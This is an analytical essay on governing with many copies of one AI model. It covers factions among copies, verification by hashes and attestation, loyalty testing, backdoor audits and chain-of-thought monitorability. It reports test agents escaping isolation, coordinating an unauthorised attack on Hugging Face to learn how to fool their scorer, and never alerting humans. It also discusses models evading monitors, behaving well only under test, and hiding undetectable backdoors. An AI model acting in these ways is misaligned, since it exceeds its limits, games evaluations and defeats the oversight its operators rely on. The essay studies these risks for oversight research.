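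*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teacher in these studies always favours the animal, so they cannot distinguish a student that says "owl" because it has acquired the preference from one that has merely become more likely to mention owls. The studies are good evidence that training can carry hidden traits between copies, but weaker evidence that it carries goals.

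### Specialists that cannot be merged

Hanson argued in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies that adapt to different tasks may become impossible to merge into one mind that has everything they learned. The government could instead keep a single all-purpose version, but the version that performs best on average may be much worse at each task than that task's best specialist.

Suppose a copy trained for tax work scores 95 at taxes and 60 at defence, a copy trained for the frontier scores the reverse, and the best all-purpose copy scores 80 at both. The all-purpose copy has the highest average, but a government that uses it everywhere scores 15 points lower in each post than it would with the specialist.

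Specialisation might be harmless if each copy's goal stayed the same while its skills changed. Hanson doubted that values can be separated from the rest of a mind and stored in a small file that every copy could keep unchanged, which is roughly what he took Shulman to be assuming. As the parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work.

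Emergent misalignment supports Hanson's worry, because training a model on code changed what it said about dictators. Nadaf's method of preventing this also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. But that behaviour was bad advice, and the model might still have learned an honest skill. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on proper answers show that a copy can learn a job while showing little misalignment on their tests. Hanson's worry therefore applies most to copies that learn from bad examples, and an official in the field will meet many bad examples.

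Patel is much more hopeful about merging. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he suggests that the copies could write summaries for the firm's central AI, send it their internal representations directly, or have particular insights edited into its weights. He expects the copies to differ mainly in complex skills, because facts take up so little space that every copy could store most of them. He is making a forecast and offers no experiment in which such a system works.

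The simplest way to merge two fine-tuned copies is to add both sets of changes to the original weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{tax}} + \Delta_{\text{frontier}}$$

If tax training raised a weight by 0.2 and frontier training lowered it by 0.2, adding the two changes would return the weight to its original value and erase what both copies had learned through it. Even when the changes do not cancel, adding them is not the same as learning both jobs together. Nadaf found that training a model on bad advice about four subjects at once made it more broadly misaligned than adding up separately trained changes would predict, although the total amount of bad data was the same.

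The sum also includes any change in the copies' values. An operator may not be able to remove the bad changes after merging. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a disposition out of a model's weights after training, and none worked.

Another option is to train one copy on another's output. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a model to count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the first one's answers to general instructions. The fresh copy's accuracy rose by 16.8 points from about 27 percent. In a second version with a new teacher model, the student reached 59.8 percent. A student built on a different model gained almost nothing. Copies therefore have an advantage here, but they did not acquire much of the teacher's skill. The experiment tested whether a skill would transfer through unrelated text, so training directly on letter counting would probably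 have worked better.

The court could also leave the weights unchanged and let its officials share their notes. This avoids the problem of merging weights, but officials can pick up habits as well as facts from notes. Arike and colleagues had GPT-4o mini continue from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's records, and it drifted less than when it continued from its own. When Claude continued from GPT-4o mini's records, it began to buy the wrong stocks, which it had never done before. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but later results from Menon and colleagues suggest the same pattern. Sharing short summaries instead of full records would give officials less bad conduct to imitate, but it would also lose details that somebody might need.

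A cautious court might therefore keep one set of weights for the whole service and give each official a manual for its post. The tax collector and the commander could then trade places by trading manuals, and there would be no specialists to merge. The manual could list what every household owes, but it would help less with recognising a false ledger, which people usually learn to do by working through hundreds of real ones.

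## Factions and shared faults among copies

If the goals of 1,500 magistrates each drift a little in a different direction, the officials become slightly unreliable but probably don't conspire, because few of them want the same thing. But if the court fine-tunes one copy for frontier work and uses copies of the result to command 500 forts, any change the training made to its goal will be present in all 500 commanders. They may all care more about walls than about granaries, for example, and could begin to act as a faction.

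### What a faction of copies would need

To do that, the commanders would need a common aim, a way to recognise each other, a channel for coordinating, and something to gain by acting together.

Later training is the most dependable source of a common aim, because every copy of the retrained file has the aim and keeps it when its context is cleared. A shared role is a weaker source. Commanders ordered to get the most silver for "my fort" will compete over each year's budget, though they would all support a bigger total budget for forts.

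Commanders could easily identify one another because their posts are public, but it may be harder for them to know how alike they are. A reader's comment on *AGIs as collectives* lists nine degrees of similarity. The most similar are copies that match bit for bit. Less similar are copies with the same weights but no shared memories, then models trained separately from a common ancestor, and finally models with different designs. A faction could form at more than one of these levels. The 500 commanders could unite against the rest of the service, or the whole service, which has a common ancestor, could unite against the court.

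The court could try to close the channel by limiting what copies send each other. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that a group of AI systems might be easier to understand if they communicated at a lower rate. The same commenter replied that the systems would then compress their messages, and well-compressed data looks like noise to anyone who can't decompress it.

The commanders also need something they can get only by working together, such as new walls that the court doesn't want to pay for. The court can easily replace one commander who stops sending reports. It would have much more trouble replacing 500, since any replacement with frontier training would come from the same file and have the same loyalty to forts. Resets would remove that loyalty only if the court went back to a file from before the frontier training, and the commanders would then lose their skills too.

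### Favouritism within clans of copies

Hanson compared copies of one emulated person to a family clan. He predicted that firms and cities of emulations would protect themselves against such clans by watching closely for nepotism and not relying too much on any one of them. Farming societies relied heavily on clans whose members lived, worked and married together. Industrial economies had to suppress clans, giving up some cooperation, because they needed people who would move to a new city, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. Copies would have even stronger reasons than relatives to help each other.

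Shulman's government does the opposite, since its whole bureaucracy is one clan. Nepotism matters less when every candidate for a post is a copy of the same saved state, but it would matter where copies worked alongside people or other models. A copy might appoint another copy over a better human clerk, or go easy on a copy whose accounts it was auditing.

Hanson reasoned by analogy with families, but an AI model might not care about its copies. Researchers have begun to test whether current models care about theirs.

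A model must recognise its copies before it can favour them, and the evidence that models can do this is mixed. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models. After further training, models that were better at this also had a stronger preference for their own writing. But the paper also cites Davidson and colleagues, who asked models to pick out their own earlier answers and found no consistent ability to do so. The models seemed to choose whichever answer was best.

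Long and Teplica avoided the question of recognition by telling models whom they were playing. In each of 20 rounds, two players got 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. Each point in the pool returned only 0.8 to the player who gave it, but if both players gave everything, each ended the round with 16 points instead of 10. The experimenters told four models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

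This label changed average contributions by up to about 4 points, though not in a consistent direction. Three of the four models tended to give less to a supposed copy when told to put the common good first, and more when told to be selfish. Much of this pattern disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round. For example, when both players were told to be selfish, the extra amount OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a supposed copy fell from 2.98 points to 0.15.

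In a third study, four instances of the same model actually played together. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to pursue the common good, gave up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing with copies of itself. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, given selfish instructions, gave less when told the same. Only 7 of the 12 results were statistically significant. The models reacted to being told about copies but showed nothing like steady loyalty to them.

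### Cooperation between models that think alike

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models, most of them newer, on a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When they did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of trials at a score of 80 percent but stopped cooperating at higher scores. The researchers ran only ten trials at each score.

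The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this cooperation was selfish. They nearly always considered their own payoff and rarely mentioned the total payoff. As the score rose, more of them reasoned as Hofstadter had hoped people would. A faction that depended on such reasoning could break up once its members' situations differed.

A faction based on similarity would also be easy to infiltrate. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when told that their similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models that judged similarity by reading another model's answers and explanations often overestimated it. On very hard exam questions, they rated each other as highly similar even though their answers frequently differed.

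Larger groups were harder to hold together. Kundu and colleagues offer a formula that helps to explain why. Suppose that a player who considers switching to a new strategy expects each of the other *n* − 1 players to make the same switch with probability *b*. If no player then wants to switch, the most that each can be losing, compared with the best strategy they could all adopt together, is

$$R\,(1 - b^{\,n-1})$$

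where *R* is the difference between a player's best and worst possible payoffs. With *b* at 0.99, two copies can lose at most 1 percent of *R*. A hundred copies can lose up to 63 percent, and for 1,500 the formula guarantees almost nothing. This is a worst case, and in the group game that the researchers tested, full cooperation should be the only stable result whenever *b* is above one half. The models still found it much harder to cooperate in that game than with a single partner. Two or three commanders might manage to conspire just by reasoning alike, but 500 would probably need to communicate.

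Instructions can also divide instances of the same model. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) compared strategies that two language models wrote for a repeated game under aggressive, neutral or cooperative instructions. Neutral strategies cooperated with each other in almost every round, and so did cooperative ones. Aggressive strategies usually began by defecting, but they cooperated more with each other than with the rest. The strategies reacted to their opponents' moves and had no information about group membership, so they were sorting by behaviour rather than favouring their own group.

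### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of AI agents met all four conditions for a faction. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, studied about 1,300 transcripts and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

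About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Each agent had the agent-relative goal of passing its own task, but one agent's success didn't hurt the others. Many also shared a problem, because a flaw in the test had made their tasks impossible. A general way to fool the automated scorer would help all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

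The agents organised themselves by task. Agents with the same task called each other "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed teams. METR noticed that agents often understood very short messages immediately, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models doing similar work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this purpose.

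The agents also developed a hierarchy. The agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated part of the work. During the attack, other coordinators assigned agents to separate "lanes". An agent could claim a piece of work, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. These conventions didn't always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, and others complained that their work had been overwritten.

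Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. One reluctant recruit reasoned, "We should obey collective." This is close to the self-sacrifice that Shulman expected of superorganisms, except that it served a group the agents' operator had never authorised.

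METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or something similar. Twenty-five were following an assignment or division of labour. METR did not check these classifications in detail.

It is also unclear how much the agents' similarity contributed. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they might have behaved this way without any special loyalty to copies. Nobody ran the same test with unrelated models.

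The attack lost momentum early on July 12, when many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. But a later set of agents found the message board and started signing messages, as the earlier agents had. A court that replaced its disloyal officials with fresh copies would also have to find and remove the old officials' correspondence.

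### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board took no part in the attack, but this does not show that they had different goals. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 percent soon joined, so at most 53 of the 500 came from this group. The other 450 or so had presumably stopped running before the attack or found the board too late to be counted in the group. Some of the agents METR describes stopped on July 9, two days before the attack.

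METR describes one agent that refused entirely because it considered the activity malicious, and another that continued but held back from an action that could have disrupted Hugging Face's systems. It also says that a small fraction of the agents on the board kept to their own tasks, but it does not break down how many refused, were busy or did not know about the attack. Many of the agents that joined the attack had recognised that it was outside their instructions.

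None of these agents told a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Others reported problems to the message board instead.

If 1,200 people had each had an independent half-percent chance of informing the authorities, the chance that none of them would do so would have been about 1 in 400. The agents' silence was therefore probably not a coincidence. They may all have been reluctant to report for the same reason, or they may have had no obvious person to tell. An operator could fix the second problem fairly easily by providing a channel for reports.

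### When every copy makes the same mistake

The agents at Hugging Face also shared a false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out the answers that the test required, but they did not submit them because they feared being disqualified. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check. They had got the idea from a paper about the test, and human contestants who had read the same paper might have made the same mistake. But the belief survived even though more than 1,000 agents were on the board.

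This weakens an obvious way to make a service of copies more reliable, which is to have several of them decide each case and follow the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two copies are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If each copy errs 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three copies will be wrong 2.8 percent of the time, and the majority of five will be wrong 0.9 percent of the time. If all the copies make the same errors, voting doesn't help.

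| Copies voting | Errors independent | Half of each copy's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

In the middle case, a fault in the weights makes every copy wrong in the same 5 percent of cases, and the remaining errors are independent. Adding more copies brings the error rate closer to 5 percent but never below it, even if all 1,500 magistrates vote, because voting only removes mistakes that come from random draws or from one copy's unusual context.

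Using a different model might help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and colleagues that models from different companies often make similar errors. They also warn that widespread similarity could amplify failures, for example in financial markets. Their own tests suggest that similarity depends on the subject. Five models gave much the same answers to moral dilemmas and personality questions, but agreed far less on very hard exam questions.

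A reviewer can share the faults of the agent it is reviewing. METR's investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to review it. These reviewers often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had given malicious material an innocent description, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was, since other agents had approved it. METR found no specific evidence that either reviewer had deliberately misled it. It had no unrelated model to compare them with, so the leniency may be a general weakness of AI reviewers rather than something copies do for each other.

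### Why an army benefits from disagreement

Differences among human officers can start a coup or stop one. An ambitious general needs other generals to join him or at least stay out of it, and any of them might refuse or warn the ruler.

Suppose a ruler has ten generals, each with a 5 percent chance of being disloyal. If their loyalties are independent, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one is disloyal, but only about one chance in ten trillion that all ten are. If the generals are copies with the same goal, both chances are 5 percent, so a mutiny is much less likely but would include all ten generals.

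Real generals don't decide independently of one another, because they go to the same academies, hear the same rumours and often wait to see which side is winning. Copies of an agent won't be perfectly alike, as the agent that refused to attack Hugging Face shows, but its refusal had little effect because it did not warn anyone. A ruler who relies on disagreement for protection needs officers who will report or resist a plot, not just stay out of it.

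He could restore some of this protection by staffing his army with copies of several unrelated models, so that each group could watch the others, much as the Song emperors kept rival ministers in office. But his officers would again have different goals, and he would have to guard against the clan favouritism that Hanson predicted. Different models also might not keep each other in check. Instances of two models joined the attack on Hugging Face, although both models came from the same developer, and models from different developers might have disagreed more.

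## Verifying a copy and verifying its goal

A ruler has to know what he is appointing, whether he staffs his army with one model or several. Premise 3 was that somebody can verify that the copies share the intended goal. An inspector who visits a county office could check whether the model file stored there matches the one the court approved, and whether the office is running that file and with what instructions. The inspector could then try to find out whether the model's goal is the one the court wanted. Engineers know how to compare files and are making progress on checking what a machine is running, but neither skill helps them check a model's goal.

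### Checking the stored file

Inspectors can compare two large files with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one bit of the file produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, and a 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so two different files will not match by accident. An inspector could check hundreds of gigabytes of weights against the court's hash, written as 64 characters on a slip of paper.

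A match shows only that the county has the same file as whoever calculated the court's hash. If a clerk in Beijing swapped the file before the hash was calculated, all 1,500 counties would match the wrong one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tracing a file further back by rerunning parts of its training and comparing the hash of the resulting weights with the hash of the weights in use. This would show that the file came from the training its developer declared, but not what the model learned.

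### Checking what is running

A county office could show inspectors the approved file and run a different one. Hardware attestation can catch this. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the machine where even the operating system can't read or alter a running program.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how attestation works. The hardware measures the startup process, the operating system and the program that will run the model, then lists the results in a report and signs it with a secret key. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones. A request usually includes a new random number for the chip to sign, so the office can't send an old report.

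If the protected environment also hashes the weights, the court can compare the model in use with the model that passed its tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that this would be feasible in one to four years, but left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page lists three generations of its AI hardware that support attestation.

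Checking an instance's weights is not enough to verify its goal, because two instances with the same weights can have different goals if their orders differ. An operator can include a fixed system prompt in what the hardware measures, but the rest of the context changes with every message. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete record, in which chips sign a certificate for each output, confirming which model produced it and from which input. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, might also prevent the office from deleting certificates. The court could then find out exactly what a magistrate had read before a ruling, although somebody would still have to identify which of several hundred petitions had made the magistrate harsh.

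All of this depends on the chip's key staying secret and its measurements being accurate. Baker and colleagues call the record of such security features mixed at best, and note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the ones made by leading companies. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips still needs research and development before governments could rely on it.

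Attestation also covers only the chips the inspector knows about, so an office with hidden chips could run anything on them.

### Why these checks do not reach the goal

Hashes and attestation check whether a copy matches a reference, whatever the reference's goal is. If the reference were an agent that embezzles, 1,500 exact copies of it would all pass. An inspector can't look up the goal in the weights either, because nobody wrote it there.

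Baker and colleagues point out a similar gap in treaties. Even if inspectors can prove that a rival's model scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities, someone must still show that a low score means the model is safe.

The two kinds of check work well together. The court can examine one copy's goal thoroughly, then use hashes and attestation to establish that the same model is on duty in every county. But if the court misjudges that copy's goal, it will be wrong about all the others too.

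### Simulated temptations

Forethought proposes several ways to examine a system's loyalty. The simplest is to test copies in simulated situations, as in Shulman's staffing procedure. Examiners would run extra tests of high-stakes situations, such as a crisis in which one official holds a pivotal post, or a case in which an official sees a colleague behave suspiciously and should report it. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reported the plan to a human, so testing whether agents report their colleagues would have been useful there.

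A disloyal official that recognises a simulation can behave well until it ends. Forethought argues that examiners at least as capable as the official would spot any clue that gave the test away, and could design tests that left the official unsure whether it was being tested. If the official is more capable than its examiners, they might miss a clue that it notices. For a slightly more capable official, Forethought only hopes that several examiners with more computing power could check each decision.

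Uncertainty about tests can also deter betrayal. Suppose a disloyal general values a successful coup at 1,000 and would lose 10 by attempting one in a simulation. If a share *t* of the opportunities it sees are simulated, it will act only if

$$1000\,(1-t) > 10\,t$$

The general therefore behaves well as long as simulated opportunities outnumber real ones by more than 100 to 1. A court that can copy its general could easily run that many simulations. But the general's good conduct would then not be evidence of its goal, and would end when the general learned to tell simulated opportunities from real ones.

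The Hugging Face agents showed that a model's beliefs about a test can change its behaviour. They knew they were being tested, and they withheld correct answers because they expected somebody to check for cheating. An examiner who saw only the missing answers might have concluded that the agents lacked the ability to answer. In The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says that China's latest AI safety framework lists models deceiving their evaluators as a risk.

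### What a million clean tests can show

Even if officials never recognised a test, a clean record would leave room for rare failures. Suppose each decision has the same probability *p* of being disloyal, and the examiners run *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, they can rule out any *p* large enough to make this less than 5 percent, so the highest failure rate they have to allow for is given by

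$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After a million clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 3 in a million. The table shows what this would mean for a service that makes a billion decisions a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

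These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But an official that betrays the court once in ten million decisions has a 90 percent chance of passing a million tests, and a service of such officials would betray the court about 100 times a day.

The calculation also makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the tests are independent, but copies facing the same scenario will usually respond similarly. If the examiners ran 1,000 scenarios 1,000 times each, and failure depended almost entirely on the scenario, they would have roughly 1,000 independent tests and should use the first row of the table. The second assumption is that the tests resemble real decisions and come up in the same proportions. Examiners might manage this for next year's tax cases, but they can't sample problems that will arise over the next century.

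Failures with the same average rate can be spread out over time or happen all at once. One failure in a million decisions could mean 1,000 unrelated betrayals every day. An empire could survive that, since the Qing survived far more theft. The same rate could also mean 2,700 years of perfect service followed by one day when every copy fails. This second pattern is more likely when officials share the same weights than when they are people.

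Permanence is much harder to demonstrate. To show from tests alone that a state had an even chance of lasting a million years, examiners would have to simulate more than four million years of government without a collapse. They would need both a record of the officials' good behavior and some understanding of why they behave well.

### Inputs that testers cannot produce

Forethought acknowledges that examiners can't create every situation. Some last too long to simulate easily, such as twenty years at a frontier fort. Others are hard to create but easy to recognise. RSA-2048, for example, is a published 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. Nobody has publicly found the primes, but anyone who saw them could check them by multiplying. A disloyal system could therefore behave perfectly until somebody showed it the primes, and examiners couldn't test for this because they wouldn't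 have the primes either.

Forethought's first remedy is to supervise a system whenever it meets an input it could recognize as unprecedented. This is sensible, but a war or a disputed succession would present thousands of officials with such inputs at once, and might overwhelm their supervisors.

The other remedy is to read the system's internal computations. If examiners could see that an AI official was trying to work out whether it was being tested, they would have reason to suspect it even if it then behaved well. They might also be able to edit its beliefs so that it took the test for a real situation, then watch what it did, or they might look directly for a hidden goal. Many examiners could each study a small part of the system if it was too much for one to analyse, or if its thoughts might corrupt anyone who studied all of them.

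Forethought is uncertain whether future systems will be this readable. It thinks an institution that chose its systems partly for readability and spent heavily on analysing them would more likely than not succeed eventually.

### Thousands of interviews

Examiners could also interview thousands of copies separately. Forethought gives the example of an emulated human. Examiners would interview some copies under great stress and others while relaxed or drugged, and a few copies might first live for years in an unusual environment. Software trained to recognise lies and emotions would monitor the emulated brain throughout. Forethought thinks the interviews alone would give an excellent understanding of a person's goals.

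I am less sure about this for a system that intends to deceive. Police question suspects separately because people who haven't agreed on a story tend to contradict each other. Copies that start with the same memories and the same reasons to lie may well invent the same story independently. Varying the conditions would help, since a copy might slip when exhausted, but consistent answers from a thousand copies would still be much weaker evidence than consistent answers from a thousand strangers.

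### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can measure how good auditors are by planting a secret in a model and asking them to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

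The auditor was another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target model and then made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any of them was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 percent with the best extra tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, which sometimes brought out things that the target would not mention in conversation.

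Tools that read or altered the models' internal activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from examples. One tool, which pushed the target's activations towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence, but the auditor failed to use it, mistook it for noise or drew the wrong conclusion.

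How a model learned its secret mattered a great deal. The best tool found 86.6 percent of the secrets in models that were trained on documents and had weaker training against confessing, but it gave little advantage on models that were trained on examples and had stronger training against confessing. An official that picks up a bad goal on the job will probably learn it from examples, so the harder cases seem more relevant to the court.

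Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable auditor might have found more. But Haiku was told that there was a planted behaviour to identify, which a real inspector wouldn't know. Every model in the set had one, so the results also don't show how often the auditor would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. For now, an audit of this kind that finds nothing is modest evidence that a model is loyal.

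### Planted behaviour that no examiner can find

Auditors may never find some secrets, even as they improve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, a mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by slightly changing an application. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

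They proved two main results, both of which assume, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution. First, any model can contain a backdoor such that examiners who can only query the model cannot find even one input on which it differs from the original. Second, a backdoor can be undetectable even to examiners who can also read all the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only particular methods for training very simple networks.

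The stronger result therefore rules out any efficient method of inspection that is certain to work on every kind of model, but it does not show that a large language model could hide a goal from somebody who reads its weights. It is also about deliberate sabotage, and no cryptography would protect a goal that a model acquired by accident. The ruler's main worry should be the people who train his magistrates. If one of them planted such a backdoor before the court approved the file, all 1,500 copies would have it, and their hashes would still match the approved file's.

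A saboteur with less control over training can hide much less. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Kaneko proved that a defender can rerun any procedure that teaches the model to recognise a secret trigger this way and learn to recognise the trigger too, given full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, every effective backdoor was recoverable.

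However, the defender needs examples of the trigger and may get them only after an incident, so Kaneko's result might not help the court prevent a first betrayal. It would help the court investigate that betrayal and prevent the next.

The court could also supervise the training instead of searching the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove it had run an agreed procedure correctly, using random numbers it had not chosen. This works if the trainer contributes only computing power. It is much harder if the court also depends on the trainer's expertise, because the court can't specify the right procedure in advance.

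### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. This is the easiest way to see part of why a model acts as it does, but it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It also evaded monitoring in some tests where it was told to do so.

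OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade its monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in its reasoning, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

A model might draw fewer flags because it behaves better or because it reveals less. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depended partly on its written reasoning, the drop is weaker evidence of that than it would be if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

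Other changes could make reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same parts of the network several times so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. The safety experts who objected were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Forethought hopes that an institution would choose its systems for readability, which assumes that the institution can accept some loss of performance. A dominant empire could, but companies competing with each other may not be able to.

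### Who checks the examiners

Each check relies on somebody or something that also needs checking. For example, Intel's attestation service verifies an NVIDIA chip by sending the evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and copying the result into its report, so an inspector who doesn't trust NVIDIA gains little by asking Intel.

The court has the same problem with its examiners. Copies of the official on trial may share its faults, and human examiners can't review a billion decisions a day. An argument that corrupted an official might also corrupt an examiner who read the same papers. Forethought suggests that a few unaffected examiners could raise the alarm and have both the official and its examiners reset. That works only if some examiners react differently to the argument, which is less likely when they are all copies.

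Adding another layer of examiners raises the same question about the new examiners. The court eventually has to trust something for other reasons, perhaps because it is simple enough for people to inspect, or because it would gain nothing by lying. The court could also rely on several parties that are unlikely to conspire. Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea in training by having several servers jointly generate the random numbers. The numbers are safe as long as at least one server is honest, even if nobody knows which one.

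### Whether rivals could check each other

Rival powers are good candidates for this arrangement, since each would be glad to expose the other. Shulman's joint inspection teams would include copies from both states. They would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and both states could check what the inspectors see and hear. Each inspector would have its own way to alert the outside world. Messages would be short and public to make it hard to hide a code in them.

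Under the plan, each state has to trust only its own inspectors, which are copies of officials it already relies on, so neither has to verify the other's goals. But each state must also know that its inspector in the rival capital is running unaltered and that the reports the inspector reads there are real. The main problem is therefore attestation, which is hardest between rivals. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and China might each distrust the companies that design and make the other's chips.

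They suggest that rivals could jointly design simple monitoring devices and attach them to the chips. Each side could scan the devices, take apart a random sample and limit what the devices transmit. The states could also examine each other's models without seeing the weights, by running an agreed test inside a protected environment that reveals only whether the model passed. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a similar confidential safety evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy tools. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually become confident in such methods, but expect that it will still be possible to circumvent the technical ones until much more research is done.

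Their plan has six layers of verification, and three of them depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies, which often rely on human sources. States could also use these three soonest. A government staffed entirely by loyal copies would have no disaffected engineer to call the inspectors and no official for a foreign agency to recruit. As copies solve more of a ruler's agency problem, it becomes harder for his rivals to find out what he is doing.

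If the rivals instead built one shared system to enforce their treaty, as Forethought suggests, they would have to verify its goal. Each would need to be sure that the other had not planted a backdoor, and controlling the training jointly would probably reassure them more than inspecting the finished weights.

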